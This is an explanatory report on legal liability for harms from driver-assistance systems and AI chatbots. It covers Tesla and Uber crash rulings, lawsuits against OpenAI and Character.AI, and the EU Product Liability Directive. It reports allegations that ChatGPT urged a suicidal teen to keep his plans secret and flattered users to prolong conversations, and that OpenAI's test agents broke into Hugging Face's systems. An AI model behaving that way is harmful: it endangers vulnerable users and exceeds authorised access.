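On May 7, 2016, Joshua Brown was driving a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. A truck turned across the highway in front of him. Neither Brown nor the car braked, and he died when the car went under the trailer.

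NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a safety defect. Automatic emergency braking was then designed mainly to prevent rear-end collisions, and the agency did not regard the failure to stop for a crossing lorry as a defect. It calculated that Brown should have been able to see the lorry for at least seven seconds. Tesla had also told drivers to stay attentive.

That September, the NTSB named the lorry driver's failure to give way and Brown's inattention as the probable cause. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed, because it let Brown disengage from driving for long periods and use the system on a road Tesla had not intended it for. In 37 minutes on Autopilot, the car had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to suitable roads and find a better way to check that drivers were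 paying attention.

Both agencies had essentially the same facts. NHTSA asked whether the car had a defect that could justify a recall, while the NTSB asked what had contributed to the crash and what might prevent another. Brown's inattention was enough to answer NHTSA's question, but it led the NTSB to ask why the car had permitted it.

NHTSA later moved much closer to the NTSB's view. In December 2023, after a longer investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings and checks on drivers, although it disagreed with the agency's analysis. When NHTSA closed that investigation in April 2024, it reported finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver had apparently played a part. The agency now treated drivers' inattention as something Tesla should have designed for, and it immediately opened another inquiry into whether the recall had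 done enough.

### Who answered for the Uber crash?

The safety driver in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 was the last of many people who could have prevented her death. According to the NTSB's investigation, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and its classification changed repeatedly. Each change erased its record of her movements, so it could not predict where she was going. Its designers had made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, whom car clubs had begun teaching Americans to call jaywalkers a century earlier.

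Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, to stop the two systems from interfering with each other. When the software finally detected an emergency, it waited another second before acting, because Uber wanted to avoid sudden braking for false alarms. The company had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

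The safety driver still bore some of the blame. The NTSB found that the driver had been looking at a phone for much of the trip and that an attentive person would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named this inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor assessment of risks and weak supervision of its drivers, Arizona's lack of oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

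Only the safety driver was charged with a crime. In 2019 a county prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging Uber, and in 2020 a grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide. The driver pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash. The driver had real control and misused it, so this is a less clear example of a moral crumple zone than Three Mile Island. But engineers and managers had removed the second person and the back-up brake, which left the driver's attention as the only protection.

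### What did the jury decide in *Benavides v. Tesla*?

The jury in a 2025 Florida civil trial could divide the blame instead of choosing one culprit. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot engaged. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, it hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which then struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

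The jury assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the victims. Tesla owed a third of the compensation, more than $42 million. The jurors also ordered it to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and which they did not split with McGee. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million in total, even though the jury gave it the smaller share of the responsibility.

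The victims were third parties who had done nothing wrong, and McGee's mistake reduced what Tesla owed them but did not defeat their claim. If McGee had sued for his own injuries under Florida's current law and been found 67 percent at fault, he would have recovered nothing.

Their lawyers argued that the car should have had three more safeguards: geofencing, which would have prevented Autopilot from working on that road; a camera to check that McGee was watching the road; and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber and other business groups filed to support Tesla's appeal, replies that these features were not customary in 2019 and that ordinary buyers would not have expected them. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The groups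 add that a car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake for nothing and be hit from behind. They fear that companies will add fewer safety features if adding one exposes them to liability for leaving out others.

The point about false braking is serious, and a risk-utility test has to take it into account. The argument from custom is weaker for the other two features, because General Motors had been selling Super Cruise since 2017, which worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver's eyes. It is harder to tell whether either feature would have changed what McGee did. A driver who knows that the car isn't helping may leave a dropped phone on the floor, or may reach for it anyway. McGee testified that he had trusted the car to brake for an obstacle, which supports the plaintiffs, though he had an obvious interest in sharing the blame.

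Drivers can rely too much on automation even when a camera monitors them. Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways, has a camera pointed at the driver, but in March 2026 the NTSB found that over-reliance on the automation had contributed to two fatal BlueCruise crashes. It also noted that no federal rule requires such systems to record data in a crash, so manufacturers often cannot say what the automation was doing. Without that data, a driver's mistake will be easier to prove than a fault in the automation.

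Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence more than supported it. Tesla's appeal is pending before the federal Eleventh Circuit court, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The court could still reduce the damages or set the verdict aside.

### How do people divide blame between humans and machines?

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues described imaginary crashes to members of the public. In each, a car killed a pedestrian while two drivers, either of which could be a human or a machine, shared control. The main driver drove while the second watched and could step in. In some versions the second driver wrongly intervened when the main driver was on a safe course, and in others the second driver failed to correct the main driver's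 mistake.

When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, participants mostly blamed the one that made it. When both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less than the human. The researchers concluded that the public may react too weakly to faults in automated cars, so leaving safety standards to juries could be unwise. They suggested that national regulation might be needed instead.

People are not always lenient towards machines. In experiments published in 2022, Peng Liu and Yong Du found that participants judged crashes in partly automated cars more harshly when the automation had caused them than when the human had. This is compatible with evidence of leniency if people blame the machine less when they can also blame a human mistake. Most real crashes with driver assistance involve such a mistake, since the driver was supposed to be watching.

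The verdict against Tesla fits the pattern Awad and colleagues found, since the jurors blamed the driver twice as much as the manufacturer. But they may just have thought his conduct was twice as bad. They had also heard weeks of evidence about Tesla's choices, while the participants in the experiments read a few lines. The jurors awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which suggests that juries don't always go easy on companies.

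Experiments on generative AI have so far focused more on how much credit or blame the user deserves. In *Credit and blame for AI-generated content* (2024), Brian Earp and colleagues asked about 1,800 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore to judge someone who had produced helpful or harmful writing with a language model. Participants generally gave the user more credit for good results if the model had been trained on the user's own earlier work. This training made little difference to how much they blamed the user for bad results, except to some extent in China. The researchers did not ask participants to divide the blame between the user and the developer, so the study cannot show whether people would blame chatbot users the way they blamed drivers.

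### What can a count of user errors contribute to prevention?

NHTSA originally wanted its survey to help design better cars, and it treated drivers' errors as problems for engineers to work on. In the 2008 report, the agency noted that about 22 percent of the vehicles had run off the edge of the road just before the crash, which could help in evaluating stability control. It also noted that 11 percent had failed to stay in their lane, which mattered for lane-departure warnings.

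The number of crashes of a given kind limits how many a remedy aimed at them can prevent. If 22 crashes in 100 begin with a car leaving the road, a measure aimed at those crashes can prevent at most 22. But the count doesn't show which measure to choose. Even if all 22 were the result of driver error, a campaign that stopped one in twenty of them would prevent about one crash, while a device that stopped one in three would prevent about seven.

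The same reasoning applies to the AI incidents. Li and colleagues recommend teaching the public more about what AI can and cannot do. Even a perfect programme would mainly address the 23 cases of improper use and do almost nothing about the 198 malicious ones, whose perpetrators understood the technology well enough. Punishing those users may help if the police can find them, just as roadside checkpoints reduced drink-driving where lessons had failed. Developers can also make abuse harder, but Hoffmann points out that a model that refuses to write fraudulent emails will probably refuse some honest ones, because the two look alike.

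Incident counts also leave out every error that a user caught. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives the same wrong advice to 1,000 customers, and 990 of them read the packet and ignore the advice. The other ten, including Ana, are injured. A researcher who studied those ten cases would find a careless user in every one, though customers had caught 99 percent of the chatbot's errors. A clearer warning that persuaded half of the careless customers to check the packet would prevent five injuries, while a system that automatically checked the chatbot's advice against the packet would, if it worked, prevent all ten.

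## How have AI companies blamed users in court, and how have judges answered?

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death and that he had misused it. The case has not reached a verdict. Dozens of later lawsuits raise the same questions, and judges have begun to answer some of them.

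### What do Adam Raine's parents allege?

Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, according to the *First Amended Complaint* by his family's lawyers, Edelson PC. Within a few months he was telling it about suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that ChatGPT drew him away from his family, discussed methods of suicide with him and offered to draft a note. When he wrote that he wanted someone to discover his plans and stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep them secret. He died on April 11, 2025.

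The Raines' main claims are design defect and failure to warn. They bring each claim under both strict liability and negligence, so they could still win by proving carelessness if the court decides that strict liability does not apply to ChatGPT. They want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

The design claim is partly about the features of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. It remembered personal details from earlier conversations, imitated human empathy and, the Raines allege, flattered users to keep them talking. The rest of the claim is about OpenAI's instructions to the model. In 2022 ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm. The Raines allege that in May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced the refusals with an instruction to help users who brought up self-harm "feel heard and understood" and never to end the conversation.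 The model was still not supposed to encourage or enable self-harm. The Raines allege that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

The earlier refusals help the Raines because they are evidence of a feasible alternative design, one that OpenAI had already used. But a person in distress who is refused an answer may stop asking for help. A jury would have to weigh that danger against the danger of a model that continues the conversation. It could also consider a design in which the model refuses to discuss methods but still provides information about where to find help.

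According to the complaint, Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and his messages about self-harm increased tenfold. The Raines connect this to the February change, but the timing alone doesn't prove it, because he may have been getting worse for other reasons and writing more as a result. The allegations about what OpenAI could see are harder to answer. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports the family's claim that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide, while ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. Some of ChatGPT's mentions may have been attempts to direct him to help.

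The failure-to-warn claim depends partly on whether ordinary consumers would have recognised the risk. Parents who think of ChatGPT as a homework aid have little reason to expect it to become their child's closest confidant. OpenAI could reply that a warning would not have changed what Adam did, but a warning might have changed what his parents did.

### How did OpenAI respond?

OpenAI filed its answer to the Raine family's complaint on November 25, 2025. It argued that Adam Raine's death, "while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT", as quoted in Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. OpenAI said that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the chatbot. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis services or people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of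 Adam Raine* (2025).

The company also argued that Adam had broken its rules. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reported that the company's usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The company called his use "unauthorized" and said its terms of use limited its liability.

Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing". In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), he objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI defended its approach in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), saying that the family had quoted selectively from the chats and that the court needed the full picture. It gave the court the transcripts under seal and reported in December that the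 family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

The 100 referrals could help either side. In *Daly*, the case about the Opel's door latch, the California Supreme Court ruled that a jury should judge a design as a whole, including its safety equipment, so the referrals count in OpenAI's favour. But the Raines can argue that a safeguard was inadequate if it detected the danger 100 times and the conversations still continued. Much depends on whether ChatGPT gave Adam a crisis line's number instead of harmful information or alongside it.

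Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts don't settle causation either. The Raines have to prove that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his death, not the only one. Something can harm a vulnerable person even if it would not have harmed anybody else. But courts have often treated suicide as an independent act for which nobody else is liable, although they are less likely to do so when the defendant could foresee it.

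### Does breaking the rules count as misuse?

In California, misuse is a complete defence to a strict liability claim only if it was unforeseeable and was the sole cause of the injury. The first condition is hard for OpenAI to meet. It evidently foresaw that some people would use its chatbot for self-harm, because its own policy forbids it. It had also written instructions for how the model should respond to these users, and had built a system to detect them.

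Misuse can be foreseeable even when a company forbids it. Tesla told drivers to keep watching the road, but NHTSA concluded in 2024 that their inattention was foreseeable misuse. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, lists foreseeable misuse among the design questions that product liability law already covers, along with warnings, default settings, safeguards and alternative designs.

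Whether Adam misused ChatGPT in the ordinary sense is also debatable. He told it how he felt and it replied, which is a normal way to use a chatbot. OpenAI would have a better argument against a user who deliberately tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards, for example by pretending to research a novel. But even a trick can be foreseeable if it is well known and easy to block.

Foreseeable misuse can still reduce an award under comparative fault. A California jury would compare Adam's conduct with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age, knowledge and experience, and might assign very little fault to a 16-year-old in a crisis. OpenAI's misuse defence therefore looks weaker than its causation argument, which could defeat the whole claim.

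### Can terms of use limit what a company owes?

Carmakers and dealers also tried to limit their liability by contract. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co* (1964), the California Supreme Court held that a dealer's contract made no difference to a strict liability claim over a car with faulty brakes. If ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI's clause will face the same obstacle. The clause could matter more if the court decides that ChatGPT is a service, because service providers have more freedom to limit their liability for ordinary carelessness.

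Adam's age is another difficulty for OpenAI, because California generally lets minors cancel their contracts. The terms help OpenAI even less when a user hurts someone else, because the injured person never agreed to them.

### Where do the San Francisco cases stand?

Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. One was by the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23. Some of the other plaintiffs said that ChatGPT had damaged their own mental health.

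On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate twelve cases, including the Raines'. Coordination puts one judge in charge of trial preparations without merging the cases. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused all twelve cases until a coordinating judge took over, which delayed any ruling on whether the complaints were legally sound. The Raines had sued months before most of the others, so they had the most to lose from a delay.

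Judge Ethan Schulman now has the cases. In August he approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which also lists Microsoft as a defendant. By December 1, 2026, there were 33 coordinated lawsuits, and the two sides still disputed whether ChatGPT is a product or a service (Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026)). OpenAI says it is a service, which would protect the company from strict product liability.

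A newer case will test OpenAI's argument about existing illness. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family alleges that after he mentioned reading a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT brought up dark philosophical ideas unprompted and convinced him that life was suffering. The family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If the evidence supports this, OpenAI will find it harder to blame his death on problems that began before he used ChatGPT.

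Mathias died months after OpenAI responded to the Raine lawsuit by announcing parental controls, which can alert parents if a teenager seems to be in distress. Like seat belts, the controls protect only the people who use them, because parents have to set them up. Mathias's father told reporters that the family had thought Mathias was "totally safe". Parents who believe that are unlikely to look for the controls.

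Even if OpenAI wins on the law, the cases could be expensive. Chambers points out that defendants may have to disclose their design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments long before a trial. These records might show whether OpenAI considered a safer design and why it rejected it, which outsiders have no other reliable way to learn.

### Is a chatbot a product?

The best-known ruling on this question came from a federal court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months using the company's Character.AI app, which lets people talk to invented characters. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that its app was a service and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech gave users a right to receive the chatbot's words.

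In May 2025 Conway let the main claims continue. She treated the app as a product in this case because Garcia's allegations focused on specific design features, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). She accepted that the company could assert its users' free-speech rights, but declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In July she refused to let the company appeal before trial.

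Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death. No one else will decide those questions in this case, because Character Technologies and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026 on undisclosed terms. The settlement also meant that no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and judges elsewhere are free to disagree with it.

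Earlier social media cases show how judges might decide whether a chatbot is a product. In 2023 a California judge dismissed a design claim against Meta, finding that Facebook was more like a service than a product. The same year, a federal judge in California asked whether each disputed feature was a product, rather than classifying whole platforms. Under that approach, ChatGPT's memory or its age checks could be products even if its conversations were not.

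Looking at features one by one also helps plaintiffs because it is hard to trace a single harmful sentence to a defect. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses one word over another, so an injured person would struggle to show which change would have prevented the sentence. But OpenAI did decide what instructions to give GPT-4o and when it should end a conversation, and the Raines criticise those decisions.

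OpenAI could still be liable even if it won the argument that ChatGPT is a service. The negligence claims would remain, and people might hold it to the standards of a professional. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, accusing it of practising law without a licence, after somebody used ChatGPT to conduct a lawsuit without a lawyer. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame*, the suit treats OpenAI as a provider of professional services, not as the manufacturer of a defective object.

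### Do free-speech law and Section 230 protect chatbots?

If courts decide that a chatbot's replies are protected speech, people will find it much harder to win damages for what it tells them. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a lawsuit by parents whose son had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music, holding that the First Amendment protected the recordings. OpenAI could compare ChatGPT's remarks about philosophy to a gloomy song or novel. But ChatGPT generated its replies for Adam after he had told it he was thinking of suicide, while Osbourne recorded the same words for everyone and knew nothing about who was listening.

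A separate defence, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, generally protects online services from liability for content that someone else provided, such as a dangerous post by a forum member. In May 2026, National Law Review still described it as a defence that AI companies might raise. Conway's ruling in *Garcia* did not depend on it.

The Section 230 defence fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model writes the reply. An AI company could answer that the model only reworks other people's text and the user's messages. That argument is stronger when a chatbot repeats a website's text almost word for word than when it invents advice for one person. Plaintiffs can also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over design features rather than content, as they have in social media cases.

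### What if a user attacks someone else?

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The widow of one victim sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman and helped him plan the attack. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

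American law does not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime, but there are exceptions for certain relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), for instance, the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. OpenAI is not a therapist, and Florida's courts do not have to follow California's. If the gunman never revealed his purpose, OpenAI's argument that it had no duty to warn is strong.

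The argument is less effective against a claim about design. GM did not need to know that Erling Larsen would crash to foresee that some of its customers would. In the same way, OpenAI could foresee that some of ChatGPT's users would plan violence without knowing who they were. The widow would still have to show that a reasonable safeguard would have detected these particular requests and that refusing them would have made a difference. Detecting them may be hard, because someone who asks when a public building is busiest is far more likely to want to avoid a queue than to be planning an attack.

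Other plaintiffs say that OpenAI did know about a specific danger. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account the previous year because of conversations about violence. The victims' law firm, Edelson PC (2026), alleges that the shooter then opened a second account and continued the conversations. The firm also says that OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised publicly shortly before the first of these lawsuits.

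OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes a more serious allegation, that executives responsible for public relations overruled the safety team's advice to report the account. OpenAI disputes this. If the plaintiffs prove it, the company will not be able to argue that it failed to notice the danger. An apology, by contrast, does not admit that the law required OpenAI to call the police.

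A duty to report every alarming conversation would mostly affect people who would never hurt anyone. OpenAI said in August 2025 that more than 700 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in 100,000 of them wrote something alarming, the company would have more than 7,000 accounts to consider reporting every week. The case for a duty is much stronger when trained staff have already examined an account and judged it dangerous, as the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege happened.

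In April 2026 a woman in San Francisco sued OpenAI, saying her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. One of her claims in Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) is negligent entrustment. The usual example is lending a car to someone who is obviously drunk. The lender can be liable for the crash because the driver's bad conduct was the reason not to lend the car.

OpenAI said it had suspended the man's account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation. The woman's lawyers said the company had refused to act for months. A judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and to give her lawyers the chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The emergency order was meant to protect her while the case continued and did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

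That same month, Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause a federal lawsuit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT played a part in both deaths. OpenAI had pointed to a similar case already under way in state court, but Seeborg found that the state case would not resolve every claim, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. He did not rule on who was to blame for the deaths.

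### What are state attorneys general suing over?

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026. The first numbered paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) reads only "Not so", with a footnote citing OpenAI's web page about parental controls. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits on October 14.

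The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, particularly parents, that its products were safe when they were not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists the alleged harms, which include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. In November 2025, before any of these states sued, OpenAI said in its statement on the Raine case that it had safeguards to help people, "especially teens", when conversations turned sensitive, and that it was still improving them.

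Blaming users helps OpenAI less in these cases, because a deception claim depends on whether the company's statements were misleading, not on how carefully any one person used ChatGPT. OpenAI's rules might even count against it. If the company told parents that ChatGPT was suitable for teenagers while expecting some teenagers to use it in dangerous ways that its policies prohibited, the states can ask why it didn't warn parents.

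California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public. The lawsuit calls the company a "public nuisance" (AP, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). A public nuisance is a harm to a whole community, such as a polluted river, and a court can order the people responsible to stop it or pay to clean it up. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a public-nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing it was dangerous. Applying the idea to an AI model is more of a stretch, because California would have to show a danger to the public as a whole and not just a series of injuries to individuals.

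Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's tests of AI agents, which follows a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In another case that August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that when an AI agent enters a computer system, a person, not the agent, is "accessing" it under the federal hacking law. According to Techdirt's *negligence* page, the hard part is deciding which person. It could be the customer who gave the agent a task or the developer who built it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of OpenAI's own tests, so there was no customer to blame.

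## How do new liability laws divide responsibility for AI harms?

American judges are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product, a question the EU has largely settled by legislation. The EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), defines software as a product. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. Each member state has to write it into national law. California has passed a short law on AI liability, and the U.S. Congress has considered several proposals but enacted none.

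### What does the EU directive cover?

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for such products. According to its recitals, which explain the rules and guide judges but don't bind them, it makes no difference whether software runs on the customer's device, runs in the cloud or is supplied as a service. In Europe, OpenAI would therefore find it much harder to argue, as it does in San Francisco, that ChatGPT is a service and so falls outside strict liability.

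However, information is not a product under the recitals, so the directive does not cover the content of an e-book, for example. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old directive in 2021. A reader had a toxic reaction after following the advice of an Austrian newspaper columnist to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the correct time was two to five minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

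A developer could argue that a chatbot's wrong dose is no different. But Ana, the customer whose pharmacy chatbot told her to take a painkiller every two hours, would probably have the better argument. A chatbot generates its advice by running software, and the recitals list AI systems among the software that can cause damage when it runs. No court has yet decided the question under the new rules.

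Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property or lost private data. A business whose AI agent deleted its customer records would get nothing. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not qualify by themselves, which excludes many victims of deliberate misuse, such as people who lose money to AI-assisted fraud.

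The directive treats a company as a manufacturer if it develops a product or sells one under its own name. The pharmacy chain would be a manufacturer because the chatbot carries its name, and the AI company would be one because it made the underlying model. Free open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. If the pharmacy chain had built its chatbot on such a model, it alone would be liable for the model's defects.

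### When is an AI system defective?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, a standard that resembles California's consumer-expectation test. Judges must consider reasonably foreseeable use. According to the recitals, this includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The line asking Ana to check the packet would be relevant, but it would not be enough to make up for dangerous dosing advice from the chatbot.

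Deliberate misuse is less likely to count as foreseeable. In explaining one of the rules on proof, the recitals describe foreseeable use as the result of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". That probably excludes lying to a chatbot to learn how to poison someone.

The directive also extends how long a manufacturer is responsible for a product. Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. That made sense for a steering shaft, which changes little after it leaves the factory. But a company that can still update a product's software keeps control of the product, so it remains liable for defects that an update introduces and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

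Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives correct doses in January, but the AI company changes the model in March and it starts giving wrong ones. The company cannot defend itself by showing that the January version gave correct doses. It also cannot avoid liability by calling the new behaviour unexpected, because the recitals hold manufacturers responsible for products they designed to be capable of unexpected behaviour. A substantial update can also count as a new release, so a chatbot launched before December 2026 could come under the new rules.

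Manufacturers still have one defence that could be important for AI. They are not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under their control. A developer might use this defence if a model failed in a way that no known test could reveal. It would not help much against Ana, since anyone could have found the error by asking the chatbot about common medicines. Member states may remove the defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it for most products.

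### What does the injured person have to prove?

An injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, a judge can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The company may also have to create documents that organise its evidence. If it doesn't comply, the court will presume the product was defective.

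The court will also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. A pharmacy chatbot that recommends taking a painkiller twice as often as the packet allows might also qualify, though its error is less obvious because the text is fluent.

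The most important presumption for AI applies when a case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure. The injured person then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. According to the recitals, machine learning is an example of such complexity, and claimants do not have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

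Unlike the rule in *Barker*, the California case about the high-lift loader, the EU presumptions can help an injured person prove causation, which is often the hardest part of a chatbot case. How much they help will depend on how national judges interpret "excessive" difficulty. Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding language than the directive.

### Who pays when someone else was careless?

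Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a third party's act contributed to the damage. But if the injured person was at fault, the court may reduce or refuse the award.

In *Benavides*, the Florida case about Autopilot, Tesla owed the victims only a third of their compensation because the jury assigned the rest of the fault to the driver. Under the EU rules, a court that found the car defective would have ordered Tesla to pay all of it, because the victims had done nothing wrong. Tesla could then have tried to recover some of the money from the driver under national law, so Tesla rather than the victims would have carried the risk that the driver could not pay.

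If the pharmacy and the AI company are both liable, Ana can claim the full amount from either and leave them to divide the cost. But the AI company is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the pharmacy's design, such as a faulty dosage table the pharmacy added. Neither company can use terms of service to limit what it owes her.

### Which countries have adopted the directive?

Member states have until December 9, 2026, to adopt the directive, and many were behind schedule. By late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished: Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia. Twelve others had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken only early steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. According to CMS's *Transposition Time*, Northern Ireland must also implement the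 directive, even though the UK has left the EU.

These delays could affect injured people because, in general, one private party cannot enforce a directive directly against another. If Spain misses the deadline, a Spanish customer suing a company would have to rely on existing national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows.

### Why did the EU drop its AI Liability Directive?

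In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people bring negligence claims over AI. It would have let judges order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused a system's harmful output. The proposal could have covered a deployer who carelessly used a system that had no defect, such as an employer who let hiring software reject applicants without human review. The Product Liability Directive does not cover that situation, because the software is not defective and discrimination is not one of the harms the directive compensates.

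In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement on it. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament steering the proposal, objected that dropping it would benefit big technology companies.

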